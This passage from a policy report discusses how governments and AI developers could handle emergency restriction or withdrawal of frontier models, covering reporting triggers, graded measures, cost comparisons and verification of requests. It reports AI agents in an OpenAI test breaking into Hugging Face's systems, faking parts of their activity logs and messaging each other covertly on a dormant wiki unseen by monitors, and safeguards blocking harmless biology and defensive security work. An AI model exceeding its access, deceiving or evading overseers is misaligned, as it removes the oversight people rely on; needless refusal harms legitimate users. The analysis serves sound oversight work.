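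OpenAI also contacted governments, though the published accounts don't make clear when. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a Reuters article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. GovAI says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

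California did not require a report of the hack. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office testified that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three require actual harm: an injury, a death, or a catastrophe with more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

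Arnold and Llerena thought it was debatable whether the agents had deceived anyone. Mission Local reports that an outside investigation has since found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes that part of the test easier to meet. The increase in catastrophic risk remains hard to prove. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference if its officials had interpreted the definition as California's did.

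EU law may reach further. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. One gap, according to The Next Web, is that the duty to report begins only once a developer has put a model on the market. An incident involving only an unreleased model could fall outside it.

### A trigger that would have caught it

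Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, sooner than any deadline in the table required. By then the break-in had been over for a week. A shorter deadline would have helped only if it had started running earlier, from an event that did not require anyone to have been harmed.

The simplest candidate trigger is an agent reaching a network or system its developer meant to keep it out of. An on-call engineer can check this without deciding whether the model was deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe has grown. The trigger would have been met by May 26, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and again on July 5. If deadlines had run from July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8 and the EU code's five-day deadline on July 10, both before the break-in. California's 15-day deadline would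 have run until July 20.

A report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI repaired the July 5 damage but still missed the second way out. But an outside evaluator would have had reason to ask why cyber testing was resuming after two days. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating with each other.

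Arnold and Llerena would similarly widen the duty to cover information that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, or exposes a failure of safety or security. They suggest that developers send a short notice first and a full report after dealing with the incident, so that engineers don't have to write documents during an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, combines both kinds of trigger. It lists loss of control alongside ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

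Even a broad trigger won't work if the developer doesn't notice the event. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted roughly 18,000 messages to one another. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this after all the monitoring in place had missed it. An arrangement therefore needs a way for outsiders to report such events and someone obliged to read their reports.

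The Hugging Face incident alone would have been a weak reason to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. That is the company's own measurement, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough across hundreds of millions of conversations. Still, officials would have needed to test the released version before saying it posed the same danger.

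### False alarms

A broad trigger produces more false alarms, and grave findings are probably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials receive 1,000 jailbreak reports in a year and that 10 describe something grave. A quick screening test catches 9 of the 10, but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 flagged reports, about 15 percent, are grave, so officials who withdrew a model after every flag would usually be wrong, even with a fairly good test.

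That can still be worth doing if the danger is large enough. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm a measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the loss the measure would cause users. Acting makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 15 percent, a withdrawal would have to prevent harm about 6.7 times as large as the loss it causes. For the same *H*, a measure that causes a tenth of the loss needs only a tenth of the probability, so officials can ask a developer to block a few suspicious accounts on evidence that would not justify taking the model from everyone. Nobody can put exact figures on *H*, but to make the comparison officials have to say what they fear and how likely they think it is.

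If checking a screening result takes three hours and the feared attack would take weeks to prepare, officials lose little by checking first. If someone is already using the technique against hospitals, officials may have to act on the screening result alone and verify it afterwards.

A false alarm can hurt the people fighting an attack. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intruder's actions with hosted frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could download and run themselves. A sudden withdrawal would also leave other defenders unable to use a hosted model, and fewer of them would have a substitute ready.

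### Secret evidence, and who should check it

Officials sometimes hold evidence that they cannot show to the developer, such as an intercepted message from a foreign hacking group. In these cases, they are usually claiming both that a certain technique makes the model do something dangerous and that a hostile group is using it. The developer can test the first claim within hours if it receives the prompts and the model's answers. Sharing these will often reveal little about the government's sources, so an agreement could require this by default, with exceptions in writing.

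The claim about people is harder to check. The developer could name a few employees with security clearances to see the intelligence and search the company's logs for matching accounts. If that is too risky, an official outside the agency that collected the intelligence should review it before anyone sends a request. This check is weaker because the reviewer sees only the government's side, but it is better than letting the agency judge its own evidence.

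Secrecy about the terms themselves is harder to defend. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that at a meeting in August, the White House let company representatives read its new framework for overseeing frontier models but not scan or photograph it, so they now rely partly on memory. An on-call engineer would struggle to apply a trigger from a document her employer was not allowed to copy.

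No party is well placed to verify a warning alone. The developer has the logs and knows the model best. Only OpenAI, for example, could connect its own test to the attack on Hugging Face. But the developer loses money and reputation if the warning is true. The person or company that raised the alarm may be a competitor or an investor. Arnold and Llerena note that US states often lack the expertise and resources to handle national security questions.

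Outside auditors can help, provided the developer does not set the limits of their work. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigate the July incident. According to Mission Local, OpenAI confined them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warnings in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

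A government testing institute such as CAISI or UK AISI is the best candidate to lead the check, because it has the technical skill and does not sell models. It should test the same prompts as the developer's engineers, at the same time as they do, on both the public version of the model and the best competing models. For a jailbreak, a first answer within a few hours seems realistic if both sides have the access and equipment ready. If the institute and the developer still disagree at the deadline, the official in charge has to decide on the available evidence, with both findings in writing.

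## Choosing what to ask for, and how it ends

Most findings that a model is dangerous don't justify withdrawing it from all users. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have measures short of full withdrawal ready, that they could combine to suit the danger. They expected these to make developers more willing to act early, as a precaution.

Later work takes the same approach. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places the measures on a spectrum. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) classifies responses to real AI incidents, including removing a feature, refusing a class of queries and withdrawing a model. Some companies' own policies include similar steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's policy on reducing access to a model, rolling it back and discontinuing it. The AI Kill Switch Act would also grade its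 measures. But *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still listed playbooks for AI incidents as something organisations could develop.

### Seven measures, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest measure is to suspend accounts. This stops the attackers the developer has identified, at least until they open new accounts, and leaves the service running for everyone else except users suspended by mistake. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. This ratio is a poor guide to the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed. Suspension can also be too broad when the account belongs to a business. If someone misuses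 a bank's help desk, the developer may see only the bank's account, and suspending it would cut off the help desk for all the bank's customers.

Blocking one kind of use stops requests on a dangerous subject and leaves the rest of the model available, but it harms people with honest reasons to ask about that subject. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon. A newsletter from the law firm Steptoe described how the model balked at innocuous patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the filter's rules in August cut these diversions by about 85 percent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so drug researchers still could not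 use the model for their work. In an emergency, a developer could likewise start with a broad filter and narrow it over the following weeks.

Slowing or limiting access means capping the number of prompts, users or connected applications. A cap hampers attacks that need volume, such as mass phishing, but doesn't stop the model from answering a single dangerous question. It also harms businesses that send the model thousands of requests an hour. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, and lifts the cap only after several months.

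Removing tools stops the model from acting, for example by browsing the web or running code, but lets it keep answering questions. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature in July 2023 because it sometimes showed users paywalled articles, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI temporarily disables ChatGPT’s Browse* (2023). This measure harms customers who have handed whole tasks to agents. Some experienced this in October 2025, when a configuration error at OpenAI cut off search, agent mode and the programming tool Codex for some workplaces for over two hours. Programmers who have connected a model to their own tools through the API keep those tools unless the developer also stops the model from calling outside software.

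Limiting access to vetted users keeps the model running for them and shuts out anonymous attackers. It also cuts off everyone else, including small companies and researchers with good reasons to have access. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. Steptoe noted that the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. A developer can sort users only by what it knows about them, so Anthropic could not apply the June directive's nationality rule selectively. Attackers can also target vetted accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer considers keeping its approved customers connected, then decides that attackers could break into their accounts.

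Returning to an earlier version removes a fault that came with an update and leaves users with a working, usually weaker, model. It harms customers whose software depends on the newer one. For example, if the old version accepts less text at a time, their longest prompts will no longer fit. A rollback can also reach some users before others. OpenAI announced the GPT-4o rollback four days after introducing the update, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. By then the rollback was complete for free users but not for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

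Full withdrawal stops all use of the hosted model and leaves only the developer's other models running. It harms every user, including those whose work has nothing to do with the danger. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to Anthropic's models, according to SC Media UK. Some customers may also find it hard to go back to working without a model. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that staff can lose skills while they rely on an AI system and that removing the system does not bring those skills back. A hospital that plans to fall back on human staff should therefore check that they can still do the work.

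### A worked comparison

Suppose a model has 100 million users, including 1 million who work in hospitals and utilities. Someone publishes a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on the software that runs power stations and water pumps. The flaw affects only that capability, and the developer needs a week to fix it. Officials expect the attacks to cost $200 million over that week, after allowing for the chance that the warning is wrong.

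Suppose also that a day without the model costs an ordinary user $1 and a hospital or utility worker $20. Withdrawing it for a week would then cost users $833 million. A filter that blocks all requests about software security, including harmless ones, would cost them 3 percent of that, or about $25 million. The officials estimate that the filter would prevent 90 percent of the losses from attacks. Allowing only hospitals and utilities to use the model would prevent 99 percent rather than all of them, because an attacker might steal one of their accounts.

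| Measure for one week | Attack losses prevented | Service lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block software security requests | $180 million | $25 million | +$155 million |
| Limit access to hospitals and utilities | $198 million | $693 million | −$495 million |
| Withdraw the model | $200 million | $833 million | −$633 million |

The filter is clearly the best choice here, and would be worth its cost even if it stopped only an eighth of the attack losses. Restricting access to only hospitals and utilities would prevent another $18 million in losses but cost users another $668 million. That restriction is better than the filter only if officials expect attacks to cost more than about $7.4 billion. Cutting off hospitals and utilities too makes sense only if the expected losses exceed $14 billion.

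If the jailbreak turned out to work for other kinds of attack, the filter would miss those and the comparison could change. If the filter takes a day to build, the attacks on that day would cost about $29 million, while withdrawing the model for the day would cost $119 million. The officials should therefore leave the model running and ask the developer to suspend suspicious accounts in the meantime. Before relying on these figures, officials would have to ask hospitals whether patients would come to harm if a hospital tool stopped working, because the figures leave that out.

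### What a request should contain

For the filter in this example, a usable request could fit on one page.

| Item | What the request says |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Version 4.2, on the developer's app, its API and every cloud service |
| Scope | Block requests about software security for all users; leave everything else running |
| Reason | A public jailbreak produces working attacks on industrial software; prompts and answers attached |
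| Deadline | 24 hours; if that is impossible, reply within one hour with the nearest alternative |
| Notice to dependent users | Tell hospitals and utilities before the filter starts, and everyone else when it starts |
| Preservation of records | Keep the unrepaired version, the filter settings and the logs of matching requests for 90 days |
| Confirmation | Report when the filter took effect on each route and what happened when engineers reran the attached prompts |
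| Expiry date | 7 days after the request, unless a named official renews it in writing |
| Conditions for lifting | The repaired version passes the agreed test |

In the request, officials state the result they want as well as the measure, so the developer can propose a better one. Its engineers may know a quicker way to stop the same attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest warning safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. Users who discover a hidden restriction on their own may stop trusting the developer. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy a day after release when researchers accused it of sabotage. Secrecy can make sense when restricting a few suspected accounts, because investigators sometimes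 learn more from an attacker who doesn't know they are watching. In those cases, the request should specify when the secrecy ends.

Without records, nobody can later judge whether the measure was right. Frimpong's procedure for retiring an AI system includes freezing the records of its decisions. He compares Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which had no published review, with the Dutch tax authority's system for flagging fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch case found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. A preservation clause should require the developer to keep its logs but not to hand them over, since they contain users' private conversations. Officials who want to read them can use the ordinary legal process.

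When confirming the change, engineers should check that it had no other effects. OpenAI's October error also switched on a recording feature for some workplaces that had turned it off.

### Expiry and restoration

A request without an expiry date stays in force until someone decides to lift it, and officials have little reason to do so. They will be blamed if they lift it and an attack follows, whereas keeping it mainly affects users, many of whom lose only a little. A developer that is losing money on its best model will press to end the restriction, as Anthropic did in June, but it has less reason to fight for a few thousand chemists whose requests are blocked by a filter. Narrow measures could therefore last longer than withdrawals.

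The lack of a restoration test makes this worse, because no repair can satisfy an official who privately expects one that nobody can bypass. Without a written test, a government can also add demands unrelated to the flaw. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that an expiry date would have kept the June order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip". It proposes that emergency orders lapse after thirty days unless the government renews them with new evidence, and that Congress receive a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours.

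A 30-day limit seems too long for a full withdrawal. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the limit would not have affected them. A week would suit a withdrawal better, with perhaps a month for a narrow filter. The requirement for new evidence also needs care, because an unrepaired flaw may be just as dangerous after 30 days. Rerunning the original test on the current version should count as new evidence.

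An expiry date creates the risk that access returns while the danger remains. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes about much graver emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Against a hostile system, he would keep containment in place until responders have removed the threat, because relaxing it earlier would leave them facing the original threat again. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that attackers are still using. Officials can renew the request before it lapses, or the developer can keep the measure in place voluntarily.

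O'Brien and colleagues left open what should be required before a withdrawn model is brought back. At a minimum, the model has to be tested for the fault that caused the withdrawal. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its other evaluations looked good. It then added a test for flattery to its release process.

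Engineers can test a repair for a jailbreak by running the reported technique many times against the repaired version. If it fails 300 times out of 300, they can be about 95 percent confident that it works less than 1 percent of the time, provided the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers would do. They should also try variations, since attackers will, and count how many harmless requests the repair blocks, because a repair that made the model refuse everything would also stop the jailbreak.

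The agreement should also name one decision-maker and set it a deadline. O'Brien and colleagues describe a useful procedure from drug trials. When a participant in a Covid vaccine trial fell ill, the company could pause the trial while an independent safety board investigated. The board could recommend restarting the trial, keeping it paused, or restarting slowly with more testing, and regulators then reviewed its advice. But AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial, and an AI developer that has to satisfy several agencies could face similar delays. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests that a developer who needs help with the repair could call on outside experts whom it and the government have already vetted.

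Some flaws may have no fix for months. The agreement could limit renewals, perhaps to two, after which the government would have to lift the measure or seek a lasting restriction through a regulator or a court. That would keep an emergency request from becoming a permanent rule without a hearing.

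## Reaching the developer quickly and proving who is asking

A government's request to restrict or withdraw a model has no effect until it reaches someone at the developer who can act on it and has good reason to think it is genuine. Governments have little practice at making such requests. The closest everyday equivalent is the emergency disclosure request, which police have sent to technology companies for years. When a life is in danger, for example because someone has threatened a school or a child is missing, an officer can use one to ask a company for user data immediately, without a court order.

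### Emergency requests for user data

US law generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from giving them to the government without legal process, such as a warrant. Section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes exceptions when the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Paragraph (b)(8) covers the contents of messages, and paragraph (c)(4) covers other customer records, such as names and payment details.

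The company may disclose the data but doesn't have to, and an officer who is refused has to go to a judge. The good-faith standard protects a company that hands over data and later learns there was no emergency. It also leaves the decision to the company's staff, who may have only the officer's account to rely on. Neither paragraph sets a deadline.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar exceptions in their policies. OpenAI asks the officer for a name and contact details, a description of the emergency, the records and time period wanted, how the data would avert the harm, and why there is no time for legal process. It judges each request individually. Anthropic makes an exception if it believes that someone faces imminent physical harm or death and that disclosing the information without delay may prevent it.

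Few such requests have reached either company, though the number sent to OpenAI is growing.

| Company and period | Emergency requests received | Requests where it disclosed data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 28 | Not in its summary figures |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish every six months, and the 2026 figure comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for conversation content, which usually came with a warrant, but only 1 of 10 emergency requests. It doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing for the other nine. Some may have involved no real emergency, sought data OpenAI didn't hold, or been forged. Ten requests are too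 few to give a reliable rate, but officials should not assume that a company will agree to a request just because they call it an emergency.

Neither company's report gives response times, so outsiders can't tell whether an answer typically takes twenty minutes or two days. Publishing the median and slowest response times would take little effort and would give governments a first measurement of how well these teams respond to urgent requests. OpenAI's team now handles about one emergency request a week. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's team received none and so got no practice with real ones.

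### Two European deadlines

European law sets deadlines in hours, backed by fines, for two kinds of case. The first is terrorist content. An EU regulation adopted in 2021 lets a national authority order a hosting service, such as a social network or a file-sharing site, to remove a particular item or block access to it across the EU. The service must comply within one hour of receiving the order. Fines for persistent failure can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

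The one-hour deadline is possible mostly because of preparation. Each service has to maintain a contact point that accepts orders electronically, and the authorities use a standard form. Before sending a company its first order, an authority must normally give it at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure and deadlines. If an order contains obvious errors or too little information, the company can tell the authority, and the hour restarts once the order is corrected. After removal, the company can challenge the order in court, and if the order came from another EU country, the authority where the company is based has 72 hours to examine it.

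The second deadline comes from a 2023 EU regulation that allows authorities in one member country to order a service provider in another to produce data as evidence in a criminal case, normally within 10 days but within 8 hours in an emergency. The text set August 18, 2026 as its start date. Emergencies include an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, and an attack on critical infrastructure that would create such a threat. Fines can reach 2 percent of worldwide turnover. The regulation may cover a chatbot, depending on whether storing users' data is a defining part of the service, which lawyers could argue either way.

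Neither regulation lets an authority switch off a model. Withdrawing a service with millions of users is also a much bigger job than taking down one web page, so a one-hour deadline would probably lead to missed deadlines or careless work. The 12-hour introduction would work well for frontier developers, though. A government could send every one of them its form, its list of authorised officials and its phone numbers this week, without waiting for an emergency.

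### Forged requests

The emergency exception depends on trust, and criminals have exploited that. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who posed as police officers in 2021. The same week, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hackers were breaking into police departments' email systems and sending requests from genuine addresses, often warning that people would die if the company delayed. The United States has thousands of police agencies, so an employee reading such a request had no simple way to know whether the named officer existed or had written it. In November 2024, the FBI warned companies that criminals were still using stolen government email accounts this way.

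Companies have since moved many requests from email to portals where officials must first register. OpenAI takes all government requests for user data through one such portal, run by the company Kodex. A portal lets staff verify an officer's identity before an emergency, when they have time, and suspend an account if they see unusual activity. Kodex's founder told Krebs in 2024 that about 30 percent of the roughly 1,600 emergency requests it had handled in a year failed a second round of checks. Some of those requests may have come from real officers who filled in the form badly or missed a call, but the share is high enough that companies can't treat forgery as a remote possibility. A portal can't stop someone who has stolen a registered officer's login.

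OpenAI requires less for a request to restrict content, which is the nearest thing in its policy to a request about a model. The request must come in writing from an official government email address, with a legal basis and enough detail to identify the content. OpenAI then weighs the law, its own terms and the effect on users' human rights. This human review would catch many forgeries, and one message would not get a model withdrawn, but hackers can steal an official email address, as they did in 2021.

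A criminal could gain more from forging a request to withdraw a model than from obtaining a customer's phone number. A hostile government might forge one to deprive defenders of their best tool an hour before a cyberattack, and a speculator might do so to profit from a bet against the developer's business partners. Callers can use AI to imitate a familiar official's voice, so recognising the voice on the phone is weak evidence of who is calling.

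Verifying a request usually does far less harm than complying with a forged one. In the earlier example of a model with 100 million users, a withdrawal cost users about $119 million a day and the attacks cost about $29 million a day. If verification takes 15 minutes and the request is genuine, the delay allows about $300,000 in extra attack losses. If the request is forged and the developer complies without checking, six hours offline would cost users about $30 million. On these figures, checking is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 100 requests is forged. The figures are invented, and losses from a real attack could be far higher in the first minutes than later. In that case, the developer could suspend the most suspicious accounts while it verifies the request.

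### Police contacts after Tumbler Ridge

Contacts can also fail because the company never uses them. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed it. The staff saw no credible and imminent plan for violence, OpenAI's threshold for going to the police, so they told nobody outside the company.

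Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. In a letter two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, promised direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement so that OpenAI's warnings would reach them quickly. She also wrote that the company had loosened its criteria for going to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the shooter's first account. After police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and it promised to improve that system.

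O'Leary dated the looser criteria to "several months ago", so the change came before the shooting. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. If the company had rechecked the accounts it had already banned when it changed the criteria, it might have reported the shooter's to the police in time. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, seems to have noticed the same gap. After a video call in March, he said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review earlier cases under the new standards and to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national police. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the call but did not specifically confirm the review, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

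OpenAI's published policy did become firmer. An earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said that the company "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. In April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety* said that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. The April post describes automated detection, human review and further investigation of the most serious cases, but doesn't mention the Canadian contact or say how soon a warning should go out. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, objected that companies still set their own reporting thresholds and face no apparent consequences for missing them.

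The new contact was also meant for warnings that OpenAI decides to send, and it gave Canadian officials no new right to an answer. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and that its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that in October the company challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons in both disputes, and a lawsuit months later differs from an emergency. But an agreement on a contact point has to specify which way information flows and what each side must do when the other contacts it.

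### A contact system that works at night

Suppose a government testing institute confirms at 2 am on a Sunday that a public jailbreak works on a widely used model. The institute's duty officer, who handles emergencies on that shift, opens a directory that both sides updated the week before. It lists the developer's duty officer and a deputy, with a phone number. She calls, gives a case number and sends the written request through a secure portal.

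The developer's duty officer then hangs up and calls back on the number in his own copy of the directory. He must never use a number from the call or the message, because a forger would give an accomplice's number. An institute official who did not make the first call confirms the case number and the measure requested. A forger would now need to control the institute's phone line and have help from someone inside, or to have tampered with the directory. To prevent such tampering, neither side should accept a change to the directory by email, and a new number should take effect only after someone has confirmed it on the old one.

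The two sides also need a backup channel that won't fail along with the first. If the portal and the developer's phone system both run on the same cloud service, one outage could take down both. A satellite phone or a second mobile network would work, as would an agreed meeting place if their offices are in the same city. The written request should carry a digital signature, a code that only the institute's secret key can produce and that the developer can check with a matching public key. The keys should use the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and aren't affected by the weaknesses announced in December.

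Some warnings will rest on classified evidence, so at least one person on each shift should have a security clearance and be able to reach a room where they can read it. Clearances can take months, so a company can't arrange them during an emergency. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals and may not qualify, so there are few candidates. Covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before holidays and illness. A cheaper rota would have a few cleared employees on call from home, though they might have to drive an hour to the secure room.

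The duty officer also needs authority to act. In June, Anthropic's chief executive and cabinet members argued over Fable 5 in a series of calls. They had the power to decide, but they were also in a dispute with each other. A written delegation could let the duty officer suspend accounts without anyone else's approval, and block a kind of use or withdraw the model for up to 24 hours with the agreement of one senior engineer and one lawyer on call. They would inform the chief executive, who could reverse the decision, but they wouldn't wait if she was asleep or on a flight. On the government side, the directory should name the few officials who may ask for a withdrawal. A request from anyone else, including a cabinet secretary's assistant, would go to those officials first.

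A tired employee with delegated authority, facing an insistent official at 2 am, may agree to things the company's leaders would have refused. The delegation should therefore explicitly allow the duty officer to refuse or offer a lighter measure, and protect him from punishment if he used the agreed procedure in good faith. It should also require a written request before anything heavier than suspending accounts, since the form takes only five minutes and an official who can't complete it probably hasn't worked out what to ask for.

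Where a cloud company operates the model, as AWS does on Bedrock, the directory should also list that company's duty officers. Otherwise, the developer might withdraw the model from its own app within an hour, then spend the rest of the night trying to reach someone at the cloud company. Developers serving several countries would also be better off with one format for all the governments than with separate portals and passwords for Washington, London and Brussels.

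### Warnings from the company to the government

Developers should be able to use the same contacts to reach the government, since they often learn of a danger first. In late 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how prompt the reports were. The statement also doesn't name the agency that received the reports.

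The private reporting seems to have gone better than the public announcements. On December 2, the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The companies and the administration did not issue coordinated statements until December 5.

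That kind of confusion would do more harm during a withdrawal. Hospitals and banks would have to decide within minutes whether to switch to a fallback, and a government statement that contradicted the developer's would leave them unsure what to do. Even if the duty officers disagree about the danger, they should therefore agree, before the measure takes effect, on a few sentences telling customers which model is affected, which uses have stopped, and when the next update will come.

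Reporting the weaknesses was also easier than reporting a fault in a released model would be, because the companies had found flaws in other people's mathematics, using models that weren't yet earning them money. A company that reports a fault in its own best-selling product risks being asked to withdraw it. To encourage such reports, a government could promise that an early warning won't by itself trigger an order, and that officials will give the company a chance to propose a fix unless attackers are already using the flaw. The promise would need an exception for companies that report one problem to hide another.

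### A time budget for a withdrawal

The following time budget starts when an official calls about a jailbreak the developer hasn't seen. It assumes the contact system described above exists and both sides answer the phone.

| Step | Time | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the developer's duty officer | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Call back and verify the request | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| Test the jailbreak, with the institute and developer working at the same time | 3 hours | Assumed |
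| Decide on withdrawal | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| End access through the developer's own app and API | 4 hours 38 minutes | Measured once, in June 2026; an upper limit |
| Finish on the cloud companies' systems | 1 hour more | Assumed |
| Confirm on every route | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| Total | About 10 hours | Mostly assumed steps |

A prepared company could probably act faster than the June figure. If engineers could end access in one hour, the total would fall to about six and a half hours. If attackers were already using the jailbreak and officials postponed the test until afterwards, it would fall by another three hours. A rollback as slow as OpenAI's in April 2025 would bring the total to more than a day.

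Finding and verifying the right person takes 25 minutes of the ten-hour budget if there is a directory. Without one, that step has no upper limit. Verification takes 15 minutes, or about 2.5 percent of the ten hours, so a government in a hurry would gain little by skipping it. More time can be saved in testing and engineering if the developer prepares a switch for each route and the institute keeps its test equipment ready.

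A company can answer an emergency disclosure request much faster than this if it wants to, because the job is much smaller than withdrawing a model. An employee copies one account's records and sends them to one officer, while the service keeps running for everyone else. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI granted one emergency request, which concerned one account. US law expressly permits such disclosures, and the company loses no sales. Withdrawing a model interrupts service for every customer, may breach contracts, and requires engineers at several companies to act together.

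However, disclosing data is harder to undo than withdrawing a model, because a developer can restore a model after discovering that the request was forged, but a company can't get back conversations it has sent to a forger. A duty officer therefore has some reason to be more willing to pause a model briefly on a verified request than to hand over data on an unverified one, provided he can switch the model back on without the government's permission.

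## Writing the terms: agreements with government AI institutes

A shared directory and a night rota are of little use unless governments and developers have agreed what each must do when a call comes. Developers already have written agreements with the government institutes that test their models, and an emergency clause could be added to these. The details governments have published about the agreements cover testing, research and economic cooperation, but not emergencies.

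### The American agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after public release. It would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

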